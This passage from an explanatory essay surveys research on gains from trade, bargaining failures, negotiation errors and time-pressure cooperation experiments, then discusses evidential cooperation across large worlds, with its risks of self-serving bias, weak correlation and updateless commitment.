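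Without this condition, even the best price may secure almost none of the potential gains. Suppose the seller's value is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 99, and the chance that it is at most a given number doubles with each extra dollar. The buyer's value is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the chance that it is at least a given number halves with each extra dollar. Worthwhile sales are very rare, and the potential gains are spread evenly over the 100 one-dollar steps from $0 to $100. A single price reaches only the gains near it, so no price secures even 4% of the total.

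Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best fixed price guarantees a smaller share of the potential gains from trade when those gains are small relative to the good's value to the seller. If the two are equal on average, the best price secures at least 54% of the gains. The guarantee falls to 36% if the potential gains are a tenth of the seller's value on average, and to 26% if they are a hundredth.

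Lin and colleagues also prove that the best price always preserves at least 73.8% of total welfare. Total welfare includes the seller's original value, so it can stay high even when most of the potential gains are lost. For example, when the potential gains are a hundredth of the seller's value, a price that secures only 26% of them still preserves more than 99% of total welfare. The share of gains secured is therefore a better measure of what cooperation adds.

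Another simple procedure is to toss a coin to decide which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) explains that the chosen side makes the offer that maximises its own expected profit, and that this secures at least half the gains from trade that the best unsubsidised procedure could. When both sides' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller who wins the toss asks for a price halfway between their own value and $100. On average, the procedure achieves 75% of the possible gains from trade, the same as a posted price.

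The coin toss does much better than a posted price in the worst case. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, prove that it always secures at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the gains that full efficiency would give. Liu and colleagues report cases in which it secures only about 44%, so its best possible guarantee lies between these figures. They also show that the best procedure without a subsidy always secures at least half of the gains, and in some cases can secure barely more.

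| Procedure | Share of gains, values spread evenly from $0 to $100 | Share guaranteed in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price | 75% | No fixed share |
| Coin toss for who makes the offer | 75% | Between 37% and 44% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 84% | 50% |
| Procedure with an outside subsidy | 100% | 100% |

*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies procedures that charge the buyer more than the seller receives and destroy the difference. Honesty must be each side's best policy, whatever the other side reports. If such a procedure can also decide partly at random whether a sale takes place, both sides may gain far more than under any posted price, because the procedure can allow trade at several quite different price levels. It still can't guarantee any fixed share of the fully efficient gains.

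Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on each side having an incentive to lie about its value. Distant cooperators send no reports and make no payments, so the theorem does not limit what they can achieve. But they still don't know each other's values, and they have fewer ways to learn them. Even a posted price lets each side reveal something about its value by accepting or refusing.

### Haggling over used cars

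We can learn little about an ordinary sale from a worst case. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, used about 265,000 bargaining sequences from American wholesale used-car auctions to estimate what professional traders lose in practice. Buyers first bid against each other. If the final bid is below the seller's secret minimum, the seller and a buyer start bargaining, with the auction price as the first offer. Larsen estimated the buyers' values from the bidding, and used the sellers' responses to the first offer to set upper and lower bounds on the sellers' values.

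About 35% of these negotiations failed. In more than half of the failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so both could have gained from a sale.

| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by fleet and leasing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Average shortfall from the best unsubsidised procedure | $377–1,123 | $223–834 |

Private information alone explains little of this loss. Larsen estimates that the best unsubsidised procedure would fall only about $9–59 short of full efficiency, mainly because it would miss sales that offer little gain.

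Larsen suggests several explanations for the rest. The traders may have settled into unhelpful bargaining habits when better ones were possible, or exchanging offers may be an inefficient way to trade whatever the habits. The benchmark may also be unrealistic, because it assumes that everyone knows how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed, and its rules may be too complicated for people to use. Part of the 12–23% may therefore result from using a procedure simple enough for a busy auction.

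Although these traders bargain for a living, a habit of holding out too long could survive for years, because a buyer who walks away from a negotiation usually doesn't learn how low the seller would have gone. The problem is more extreme in evidential cooperation, which gives an agent no feedback at all.

### Agreements that disappoint both sides

In some negotiations, people lose gains because they imagine a conflict that doesn't exist. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments in which people had compatible interests but often agreed on something that both liked less than another available option. The paper calls this the lose-lose effect.

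Suppose two business partners are choosing an office. Both would get 10 points from a site in the north, none from one in the south and 5 from one halfway between. If each assumes that the other prefers the south, they may settle on the halfway site as a fair compromise. They get 5 points each, half of what was available. "Split the difference" is a reasonable cooperation heuristic for people who want opposite things, and these two apply it because each is wrong about what the other wants.

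The rule can also lose gains when interests conflict but differ in strength. Suppose an employer and a new employee must settle the salary and starting date. The employee gets up to 10 points from the salary and up to 4 from the date, while the employer gets up to 4 from the salary and up to 10 from the date. If they meet halfway on both, they get 7 points each. If the employee decides the salary and the employer decides the date, they get 10 each.

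Thompson and Hastie found in *Social perception in negotiation* that most negotiators initially expect the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. In the first experiment in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice that the two sides wanted the same thing. In the second, greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who had taken a side less accurate. Thompson and Hrebec note that even people who realise that their interests are compatible sometimes accept the worse agreement.

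This evidence bears on superrational cooperation more directly than the results about prices do, because the error concerns what other parties value. An agent that wrongly assumes distant value systems oppose its own can't discover the mistake by talking to them, as two business partners could. It could give up part of an aim they all share and believe it was being generous. Taking a neutral observer's view might reduce this risk, although the observers in these experiments had a real negotiation to watch.

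### Choosing between sets of rules

People may also fail to recognise a better set of rules after trying it. In *Reasoning within and between collective action problems*, Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked 193 people to play a video game in which they travelled between islands by ferry and collected coins worth one cent each. The game had three optional rules, which required players to share half their coins, pay a two-coin toll that made the ferries much faster, or rate each ferry's speed for later players.

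Each person played one version of the game for four turns and another for four, then chose which to play for the last four. People earned the most with all three rules and the least with none, but those who had tried both of these versions chose the one with all three rules only half the time. In other comparisons, people were especially reluctant to accept the toll, even though it raised their earnings.

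A second game, with 771 people, gave a more encouraging result. Players could join a club whose members saw the ferry ratings and decided after each ride whether to add one. How often members added ratings closely followed how much people earned under the rules in force. Members had chosen to join, so they may have been unusually engaged.

An agent that picks a cooperation heuristic is making the first kind of choice, between whole sets of rules. The players made that choice poorly even though they had just experienced both options and earned real money from them. Someone choosing a rule for cooperating with distant agents has no such experience.

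### Whether quick decisions are more cooperative

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people's first impulse is often to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. According to their social heuristics hypothesis, people who benefit from cooperating in daily life make it a habit. Unless they stop to think, they also cooperate where it doesn't benefit them, such as in a single anonymous game with strangers. If this were right, extra deliberation would reduce the gains from trade.

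In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) set out to repeat an experiment in which students played in groups of four. Each student had $4 and decided how much to put into a common project, which doubled the money and divided it equally among all four. Each $1 contributed therefore returned 50 cents to every member of the group, including the contributor. If everyone contributed everything, they would all finish with $8. Some students had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In the original experiment, among students who kept to their time limits, the hurried ones contributed about 15 percentage points more.

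The replication involved 21 laboratories and 3,596 people. When Bouwmeester and colleagues compared everyone assigned to each group, the hurried people contributed 0.37 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more.

| People included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to each group | +8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | +15.3 points | +10.4 points |

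The second row probably reflects who was left in each group. In the replication, 66% of the hurried people answered too late, but only 7.5% of the others answered too early. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 70%, the rest decide slowly and contribute 55%, and time limits don't affect what anyone contributes. Both groups then average 60%. If researchers remove the slow people from the hurried group only, its average rises to 70%, and time pressure seems to raise contributions by 10 points.

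If everyone contributes 60%, each person gets 60% of the $4 they could have gained from full cooperation, so a difference of 0.37 percentage points is worth about a cent and a half. Across the laboratories, the average contribution in each group ranged from 44% to 86%, so people lost between 14% and 56% of the possible gains whether they hurried or waited. Some of the generosity was unintentional, since about a third of participants failed questions about how the game worked. Leaving them out barely changed the effect of time pressure.

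Later results are mixed. A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand found a positive effect of intuition in games of this kind, but Bouwmeester and colleagues report that in its time-pressure studies the effect was only 1.3 points when everyone was included. Isler, Maule and Starmer designed tests to avoid the earlier problems and found support for the hypothesis in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018). But *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports an experiment with 837 people in which those under extreme time pressure were significantly more selfish than those who had to stop and think.

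*Altruism, fast and slow?* combines 22 experiments with more than 12,000 people and finds that intuition has almost no overall effect on altruism. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024) reviews a wider range of behaviour and concludes that intuition mainly serves self-preservation. People who rely on it avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so could put them at risk) and dislike ending up with less than others. *The Games We Play* (Teoh and Hutcherson, 2022) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In two studies with 304 adults, people looked for different information depending on whether the situation called for pure altruism or cooperation, particularly under time pressure, and this influenced their choices.

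The claim that haste in itself makes people more cooperative has therefore not held up well. The idea that people learn habits of cooperation from experience has better support, including the experiment by Callaway and colleagues. These habits can persist in a game played only once, but people acquire them where they can see the results.

The four-person game is closer to superrational cooperation than markets or negotiations are, because strangers decide once, without communicating, and nobody can punish a selfish choice. The social heuristics hypothesis assumes that deliberation always favours self-interest, which is true for players who treat the other contributions as fixed, since they get back only 50 cents of each dollar they give. But players who reason as Hofstadter did could think for an hour and still contribute everything. *Altruism, fast and slow?* raises the possibility that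 an average effect near zero hides different effects on different people. If reflection makes some players more selfish and leads others to Hofstadter's argument, a comparison of averages could miss both effects.

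## Checking a rule for self-serving bias and for partners who do not match it

Someone who accepts Hofstadter's argument can still choose a rule that favours their own side, while sincerely believing that it is impartial and that others will choose it too. In the CLR post on cooperation heuristics, Gloor calls this superrationalizing, a term Gloor first heard from Carl Shulman. A superrationalizing agent thinks it follows one rule but actually follows another, often self-serving one. If similar agents elsewhere match anything, they match the rule it actually follows, so it does not get the gains it expects.

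### Straightforwardists and Complicatedists

Gloor illustrates the problem with two imaginary groups. Straightforwardists have aims that most other cooperators share, while Complicatedists see little value in the projects most others favour.

The Straightforwardists notice that they will do very well if everyone thinks crudely and works on whatever benefits many value systems. They decide that crude thinking is good enough and assume that everyone else will decide the same. The Complicatedists worry that crude thinkers will overlook them. They decide to take special care of value systems that are hard to help and put most of their effort into Supercomplicatedism, which is even more obscure than their own. They assume that others will take the same care of Complicatedism.

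Both groups draw the wrong conclusion about others from their own choice. The Straightforwardists settle for crude thinking because their aims are popular, and the Complicatedists are cautious because their own values are at risk. Neither reason applies to the other group. The two groups share only the habit of choosing a rule that suits their own position, so that habit is all either can expect from the other.

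A made-up example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and there are too few Supercomplicatedists to affect the averages. Anyone who works on the popular project produces 4 units for Straightforwardism. Anyone who works on a neglected value system produces 8 units for it, but Straightforwardists choose Complicatedism and Complicatedists choose Supercomplicatedism. Complicatedists who work for their own values produce 4 units. Returns diminish, so an agent who divides its time equally between the popular project and a neglected value system achieves three quarters of the full result on each. The table shows how many units each value system receives per agent:

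| What the agents do | Straightforwardism | Complicatedism | Supercomplicatedism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works for their own values | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone works on the popular project | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone helps a neglected value system | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone divides their time equally | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each group follows the rule that suits it | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each group expects 4 units from its chosen rule. The Straightforwardists get 2, the same as they would have had without cooperation, and the Complicatedists get nothing. Each group would have got 3 if everyone had divided their time.

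### Carelessness and broken promises

An agent can also choose a good rule and then fail to carry it out. Gloor imagines a Complicatedist who supports the popular project for the common good, even though it does nothing for Complicatedism. She reasons that if she is diligent enough to do her part, other cooperators will be diligent too, and whoever is best placed to help Complicatedism will notice and help.

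This reasoning is sound only if she is as diligent as she needs others to be. If she never checks whether she is well placed to help some other obscure value system, her real rule is "work on the most obvious project". Others who follow that rule will never help Complicatedism. Straightforwardists have even less reason than she does to look further, because the obvious project already serves their values.

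Random choices are especially easy to corrupt. Suppose an agent promises to spend a year on a rare value system if it rolls five sixes in a row. The chance is 1 in 7,776, so the agent will almost certainly never have to keep the promise and can go on believing it was sincere. But if 7,776,000 similar agents make the same promise, about 1,000 of them will roll five sixes. If they all find an excuse to roll again, the rare value system gets nothing. Gloor warns that such illusory commitments weaken or even destroy the gains from randomising, particularly when an agent would lose social standing by keeping them.

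### Differences that can bias a choice

Gloor lists many ways in which cooperators' positions differ. Each could tempt an agent to choose a rule for reasons that others do not share:

| How cooperators differ | A possible effect on the choice of rule |
|---|---|
| How common their values are | Supporters of common values may prefer to count heads |
| How much cooperation would change their work | Those with years invested in a project may demand stronger arguments for changing it |
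| How often they think about cooperation | People whose aims clash with others' may discover the idea sooner and take it further |
| How well others know their values | Supporters of well-known values may see no need to search for obscure ones |
| How easy their values are to benefit | Supporters of easily benefited values may prefer to maximise the total |
| What they are expert in | People may think their own cause is their comparative advantage because they know it best |
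| How they respond to status | Members of a minority may drift towards prestigious projects, while contrarians may avoid them |

An agent with distant partners gets no feedback that could reveal these biases, so it has to examine its own reasons and behaviour.

### Would someone with other values choose this rule?

The strongest of Oesterheld's rules is to ask whether cooperators with other values would decide the same way. It applies to an agent's reasons as well as its conclusions. Oesterheld explains that an agent that acts only because of some consideration learns nothing from its action about agents to whom that consideration does not matter. For example, a player in the donation game who cooperates for superrational reasons learns nothing from that choice about 19 opponents who mock superrationality.

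A Straightforwardist could therefore list her reasons for thinking crude reasoning is good enough, then cross out every reason that depends on her aims being popular. If nothing convincing remains, she has no grounds for expecting Complicatedists to agree. She could also show the list to a Complicatedist, who is more likely to notice what she has missed.

A rule can be worded impartially and still fail the test. "Help every value system with at least a million supporters" doesn't name a particular value system, but someone whose own value system has 1.2 million supporters may have chosen the threshold to include it. Oesterheld compares the difficulty to that of applying Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Nobody has a precise method for identifying the principle behind an act, and it is similarly hard to say which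 description of a decision other agents share.

The test also relies on the agent's beliefs about other people. If she wrongly believes that Complicatedists secretly admire the popular project, she will think they agree with her rule. The test cannot reveal a blind spot that everyone shares.

### Would I keep it if our positions were swapped?

Imagining that one has swapped places with a partner makes it harder to treat one's own position as normal. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), in its answers to common objections, quotes a similar criterion from Paul Christiano, who thinks superrational cooperation may favour generosity towards those who would have been generous to us if our situations had been reversed.

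In the example above, a Straightforwardist gets 4 units if everyone works on the popular project, but would get nothing as a Complicatedist. Dividing everyone's time gives her 3 in either position. If she would reject the popular-project rule if she were a Complicatedist, she shouldn't expect Complicatedists to accept it now.

However, a swap between two parties can leave out a third. If the popular project gave Straightforwardists and Complicatedists 4 units each but left Supercomplicatedists 10 units worse off, the first two groups could trade places without noticing a problem. The agent has to imagine itself in every position that the rule affects, including those it knows little about.

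The answer can also depend on when the swap takes place. Someone with an equal chance of ending up in either position might accept a rule that gives 10 units to one and takes 1 from the other, because she would gain 4.5 units on average. Someone who already knows she will lose the unit doesn't have that reason to accept.

### Do I do the work I expect of others?

An agent can check its own diligence without knowing anything about its partners. If a Complicatedist is relying on strangers to spend a week each year looking for ways to help obscure value systems, she can count the days she has spent doing the same. If she has spent none, she should not expect agents who resemble her to spend a week.

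Oesterheld thinks people used to ordinary cooperation are prone to this mistake. Among neighbours, a convincing show of generosity can earn as much goodwill as real generosity, so people learn to advertise their help and watch for cheats. Between agents who never meet, only sincere attempts to help are evidence that others are doing the same. Someone who talks about cooperation but does little, or who spends her time worrying about how others might cheat, should expect similar agents to waste their time in the same ways.

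Counting hours has limits. An agent can work hard at a biased rule, and equal effort need not produce equal benefits. A person may also be diligent because she enjoys research or fears criticism, so her hours are weak evidence about agents without those motives. This test works best for catching neglect, and the other two are better at detecting bias in the rule itself.

### Partners who only pretend

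People on Earth can also deceive each other. Gloor points out that someone who thinks superrationality is nonsense could pretend to accept it and collect help from believers. (Gloor considers this a terrible idea, partly because it would damage the community's ability to reason honestly.)

A believer does not need to treat a neighbour as a superrational partner, though. Seeing how the neighbour behaves may even destroy any correlation between them, as the postal worker's predictions did in the donation game. The believer can use ordinary safeguards with the neighbour, such as contracts and reputation. The neighbour's values still matter to the scheme because distant cooperators may hold similar ones.

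Oesterheld allows one general exclusion, for agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. Cooperators know that this will not apply to them. A stricter condition is riskier, because an agent that helps only those who could reciprocate directly has reason to expect that similar agents will refuse to help it whenever it cannot reciprocate.

### Whether agents with different values decide alike

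All these checks are useful only if an agent's choice of rule is evidence about the choices of agents with different values. Gloor acknowledges that the differences between cooperators make this doubtful, but thinks it depends on how abstractly they see the decision. Agents who want the gains from trade all have reason to choose whichever rule produces the most if everyone adopts it, even though their concrete acts may have little in common because one works on a shared aim while another uses a special skill.

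People often make inferences like this. Oesterheld describes someone with a wounded right arm who bandages it with the left hand. We then expect a person with a wounded left arm to use the right hand, because we understand why the first person used the left.

Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can still reason alike, because a decision theory specifies how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. In one of his examples, 20 sadists play a donation game in which the payoffs are hours they can spend torturing someone. If they reason alike, each does best by cooperating, even though the result is more torture. In a real example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both accept the importance of non-causal reasoning but have very different values. These examples show that such agents can share a method of deciding, but not how often their decisions are correlated.

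*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives a more precise version of Gloor's answer. It relies on three claims:

- Many agents will find it natural to consider a commitment to do their best for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with.
- Agents can make such a commitment.
- Their situations are reasonably similar when they decide whether to make it.

If all three are true, one agent's commitment can be evidence of another's even if the two later have completely different options. Without such an abstract commitment, agents may not even agree on what counts as cooperating. Suppose a distant agent has a dollar and can spend it to give us $10, keep it and give us nothing, or keep it and give us $1 at no cost to itself. We might regard the free $1 gift as its normal behaviour, while the agent regards giving nothing as normal, so we would start from different ideas of what each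 side owes the other.

### The case for correlation mainly among allies

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that such cooperation should change what humans do. DiGiovanni argues that agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. Agents with the same values can coordinate, but they have no conflicting goals to trade over.

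In an earlier comment on the 2024 answers, DiGiovanni questioned whether people can make the abstract commitment. Suppose a woman sincerely intends to serve a broad range of values, and later faces a specific choice where one act would do much more for other people's values than for her own. If she performs it, is that evidence that she was truly committed all along, and that others in her earlier position were too?

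DiGiovanni suspects not, though without much confidence. The agent knows her reasons by the time she acts, and if she knows that she is not simply carrying out a fixed commitment to the broader values, her act is no evidence that she ever had one. Oesterheld gives an example of the same pattern in a different context: if we know that a sprinkler has watered a lawn, the wet grass is no evidence of rain. Her act may still be evidence about agents who face much the same specific choice, but the abstract decision was supposed to connect her with a much wider group.

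She could try to influence her future self by spending time with people who hold other values. DiGiovanni is wary of this because it might permanently change her values because of an argument she may later reject. An ideal agent could adopt new values but drop them if the argument turned out to be confused, which humans can't do. Her choice of friends and habits would also depend on details of her life, so few distant agents would face a similar decision.

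Other critics argue that what makes agents reason alike can also make their values alike. Identical twins who grew up together are more likely to reason alike than two strangers from different planets, and their shared genes and upbringing also make their values more similar. If most strong correlations arise this way, the agents whose decisions are correlated with ours are not a random sample of all cooperators. Accepting the same decision theory may also not be enough to correlate two agents' decisions, because they can still reach different conclusions if they have different evidence or interpret it differently. A survey of values on Earth, or a guess about what aliens usually want, could then be a poor guide to whom we should help.

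### Why relative correlation matters

The vast number of agents in a large universe does not answer this objection. Suppose a decision to help raises the probability that each like-minded agent also helps by *c*<sub>same</sub>, and the probability for each agent with other values by *c*<sub>other</sub>. As before, each helper gives up *b*<sub>own</sub> and gives *b*<sub>other</sub> to each of *k* agents. With many agents and many value systems, helping is worthwhile roughly when

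*k* *b*<sub>other</sub> > (*c*<sub>same</sub>/*c*<sub>other</sub>) × *b*<sub>own</sub>.

Making both correlations ten times weaker leaves the condition unchanged. But if the correlation with like-minded agents is 100 times as strong as the correlation with the others, the total benefit has to be 100 times the sacrifice. Adding more agents of both kinds doesn't help, because the like-minded agents' sacrifices grow as fast as the help from the others.

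Treutlein's model with square-root returns gives a rough idea of how much agents can gain from cooperating. If two types of agents are equally common and split their resources optimally, cooperating is worth as much to them as multiplying their budgets by 1 + *c*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is the ratio *c*<sub>other</sub>/*c*<sub>same</sub>. The gain is equivalent to doubling their budgets when the two correlations are equal (*c* = 1), but to adding only 1% when *c* is 10%.

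Oesterheld has estimated in conversation that acting on evidential cooperation is worth as much to his values as multiplying the resources of like-minded agents in his position by 1.5 to 5. In this two-type model, reaching 1.5 requires a ratio of about 71%, and even equal correlations give only 2. Estimates above 2 would therefore require something the model lacks, such as more value systems or large differences in ability. I think DiGiovanni's objection is serious because it can remove most of the gains without ruling out correlation between agents with different values.

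A correlation could also be negative, so that some agents would be less likely to help if we helped. Oesterheld thinks this is rare, because evolution is unlikely to favour minds that reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion. Negative correlation also cannot be both strong and widespread in a large group. If we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs among *n* agents cannot be below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), but it can be as high as 1/4. For a million agents, the lower limit is about −0.00000025. This limit applies to the group's average, so a few unusual agents could still be negatively correlated with most others.

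### Correlations that nobody can check

Whether an agent should cooperate also depends on what it believes about the correlation. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, let *q*<sub>C</sub> be the probability that the other player cooperates if this one does, and *q*<sub>D</sub> the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. Oesterheld shows that cooperation is worthwhile when

*b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>own</sub>/(*q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>D</sub>).

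If two players have an 80% chance of making the same choice, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit has to be at least 5/3 of the sacrifice.

In the game where each player either gives the other $3 or keeps $1, cooperating is worthwhile if the difference between the other player's probability of cooperating when you cooperate and when you defect is more than 1/3. If both players estimate this difference at 0.2, they defect and get $1 each. If both estimate it at 0.6, they cooperate and get $3 each. The first pair may never discover that they would have earned more by cooperating, because a player who defects doesn't see what would have happened if it had cooperated.

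Two agents can therefore agree on every fact they can check and still disagree about how their decisions are correlated. If one puts the difference at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, only the second cooperates, and it gets nothing. Nearby agents could learn something by occasionally cooperating as an experiment, although an experimental defection could damage a relationship that was working well. Distant agents cannot run such experiments. Their beliefs might still converge if experience with other problems teaches them the same ways of reasoning, but that is a further assumption.

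One commenter on the 2024 answers adds that reasoning about evidential cooperation could itself break a correlation. Two agents might be very similar until one of them begins this reasoning. That agent then has to ask whether its present way of reasoning is still correlated with the other's.

### Incomplete and one-way links

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that cooperators may form separate clusters, with decisions correlated within clusters but not between them. It also notes that one agent may know too much about another. If a distant superintelligence already knows everything we do, its own choices give it no further evidence about our actions. Our choices might still be evidence about what it does, which would make the link one-way.

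When the evidence between agents' choices runs only one way, it is unclear whom each agent should help. Suppose Ana's choice gives her evidence about Ben's, Ben's gives him evidence about Cara's, and Cara's gives her evidence about Ana's, but none of this holds in reverse. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively concludes that Ana should help Cara. Under the rule "help the agent whose choice is evidence about mine", Ana helps Cara, Cara helps Ben, and Ben helps Ana. Ana's following this rule is evidence that Ben follows it too, and therefore that he helps her. If she instead followed the rule "help the agent about whom my choice is evidence", she would help Ben and learn that he was probably helping Cara.

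The 2024 answers conclude that differences between agents' options reduce the value of evidential cooperation without eliminating it, though they mention unpublished work arguing that the differences make it irrelevant. They recommend leaving the details to the future and, for now, favouring actions that help a broad range of agents with little sacrifice of one's own values. This limits the loss if the correlations turn out to be weak, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni, because even a small sacrifice is a loss if nobody with different values makes a matching one.

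Gloor also leaves open whether most copies of a person's way of deciding share that person's values, listing this as a research question at the end of the CLR post. Gloor is not convinced that multiverse-wide cooperation has strong practical implications.

### Keeping terms agreed before learning one's position

Even agents with correlated decisions may stop cooperating once they learn who gains. An updateless agent tries to prevent this by keeping to terms it would have accepted before it knew its position. It still responds to new facts, but in the way it would have committed to earlier.

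In Oesterheld's cake machine example, each agent can keep one cake or send 1.2 cakes to the other. On the first day, a strawberry lover and a vanilla lover agree to send every cake to whoever prefers it. On the second day, they learn that the flavour is vanilla. They could keep the agreement, which would give the vanilla lover every cake, or they could restore the balance by counting the strawberry lover's utility double, in which case each would send cakes to the other.

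| Terms | Vanilla lover gets | Strawberry lover gets | What each expected on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| New weights on day two | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Original terms | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Changing the weights looks fairer on the second day, but if both agents know in advance that they will change them, each expects 0.4 units less on the first day. This is why Oesterheld recommends committing early. He doubts that new information would change the weights much in a large universe, because an agent would need to know how opportunities were distributed far beyond its own surroundings. But a civilisation that discovered some immensely powerful technology and no longer wanted to share its benefits could be strongly tempted to change the weights.

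Gloor gives a more familiar example in which two brothers share a pizza. If either could have turned out to be hungrier, they might have agreed in advance to give more to whoever was. An updateless brother accepts the smaller share even after learning that he is less hungry.

Gloor doubts that humans can do this for a compromise across the universe. People may accept such terms while they expect to gain, then find that they cannot follow through when they lose. They would also have to work out what they would have agreed to at some earlier time, which is difficult when they never made an agreement.

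There may never have been a time when everyone was ignorant of their position. Someone who has barely thought about the subject probably has a rough idea of whether their values are popular and easy to benefit. In the cake example, the strawberry lover should prefer the original terms to new weights as long as the chance of strawberry is above 37.5%, so a slight suspicion that the machines make vanilla would not remove the incentive to commit. But Gloor worries that it could break the correlation between the agents' decisions. If the vanilla lover commits because she has a good feeling about the flavour, her decision is little evidence of what an agent with a bad feeling about it will do. This is superrationalizing again, at the stage where the agents were supposed to be impartial.

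Gloor would therefore leave updateless compromise out of the practical procedure, but sees some merit in a weaker commitment. An agent could resolve now to act as though it had made an earlier commitment if further thought shows that making one would have been rational. It would still have to keep that resolution after discovering that it was on the losing side.
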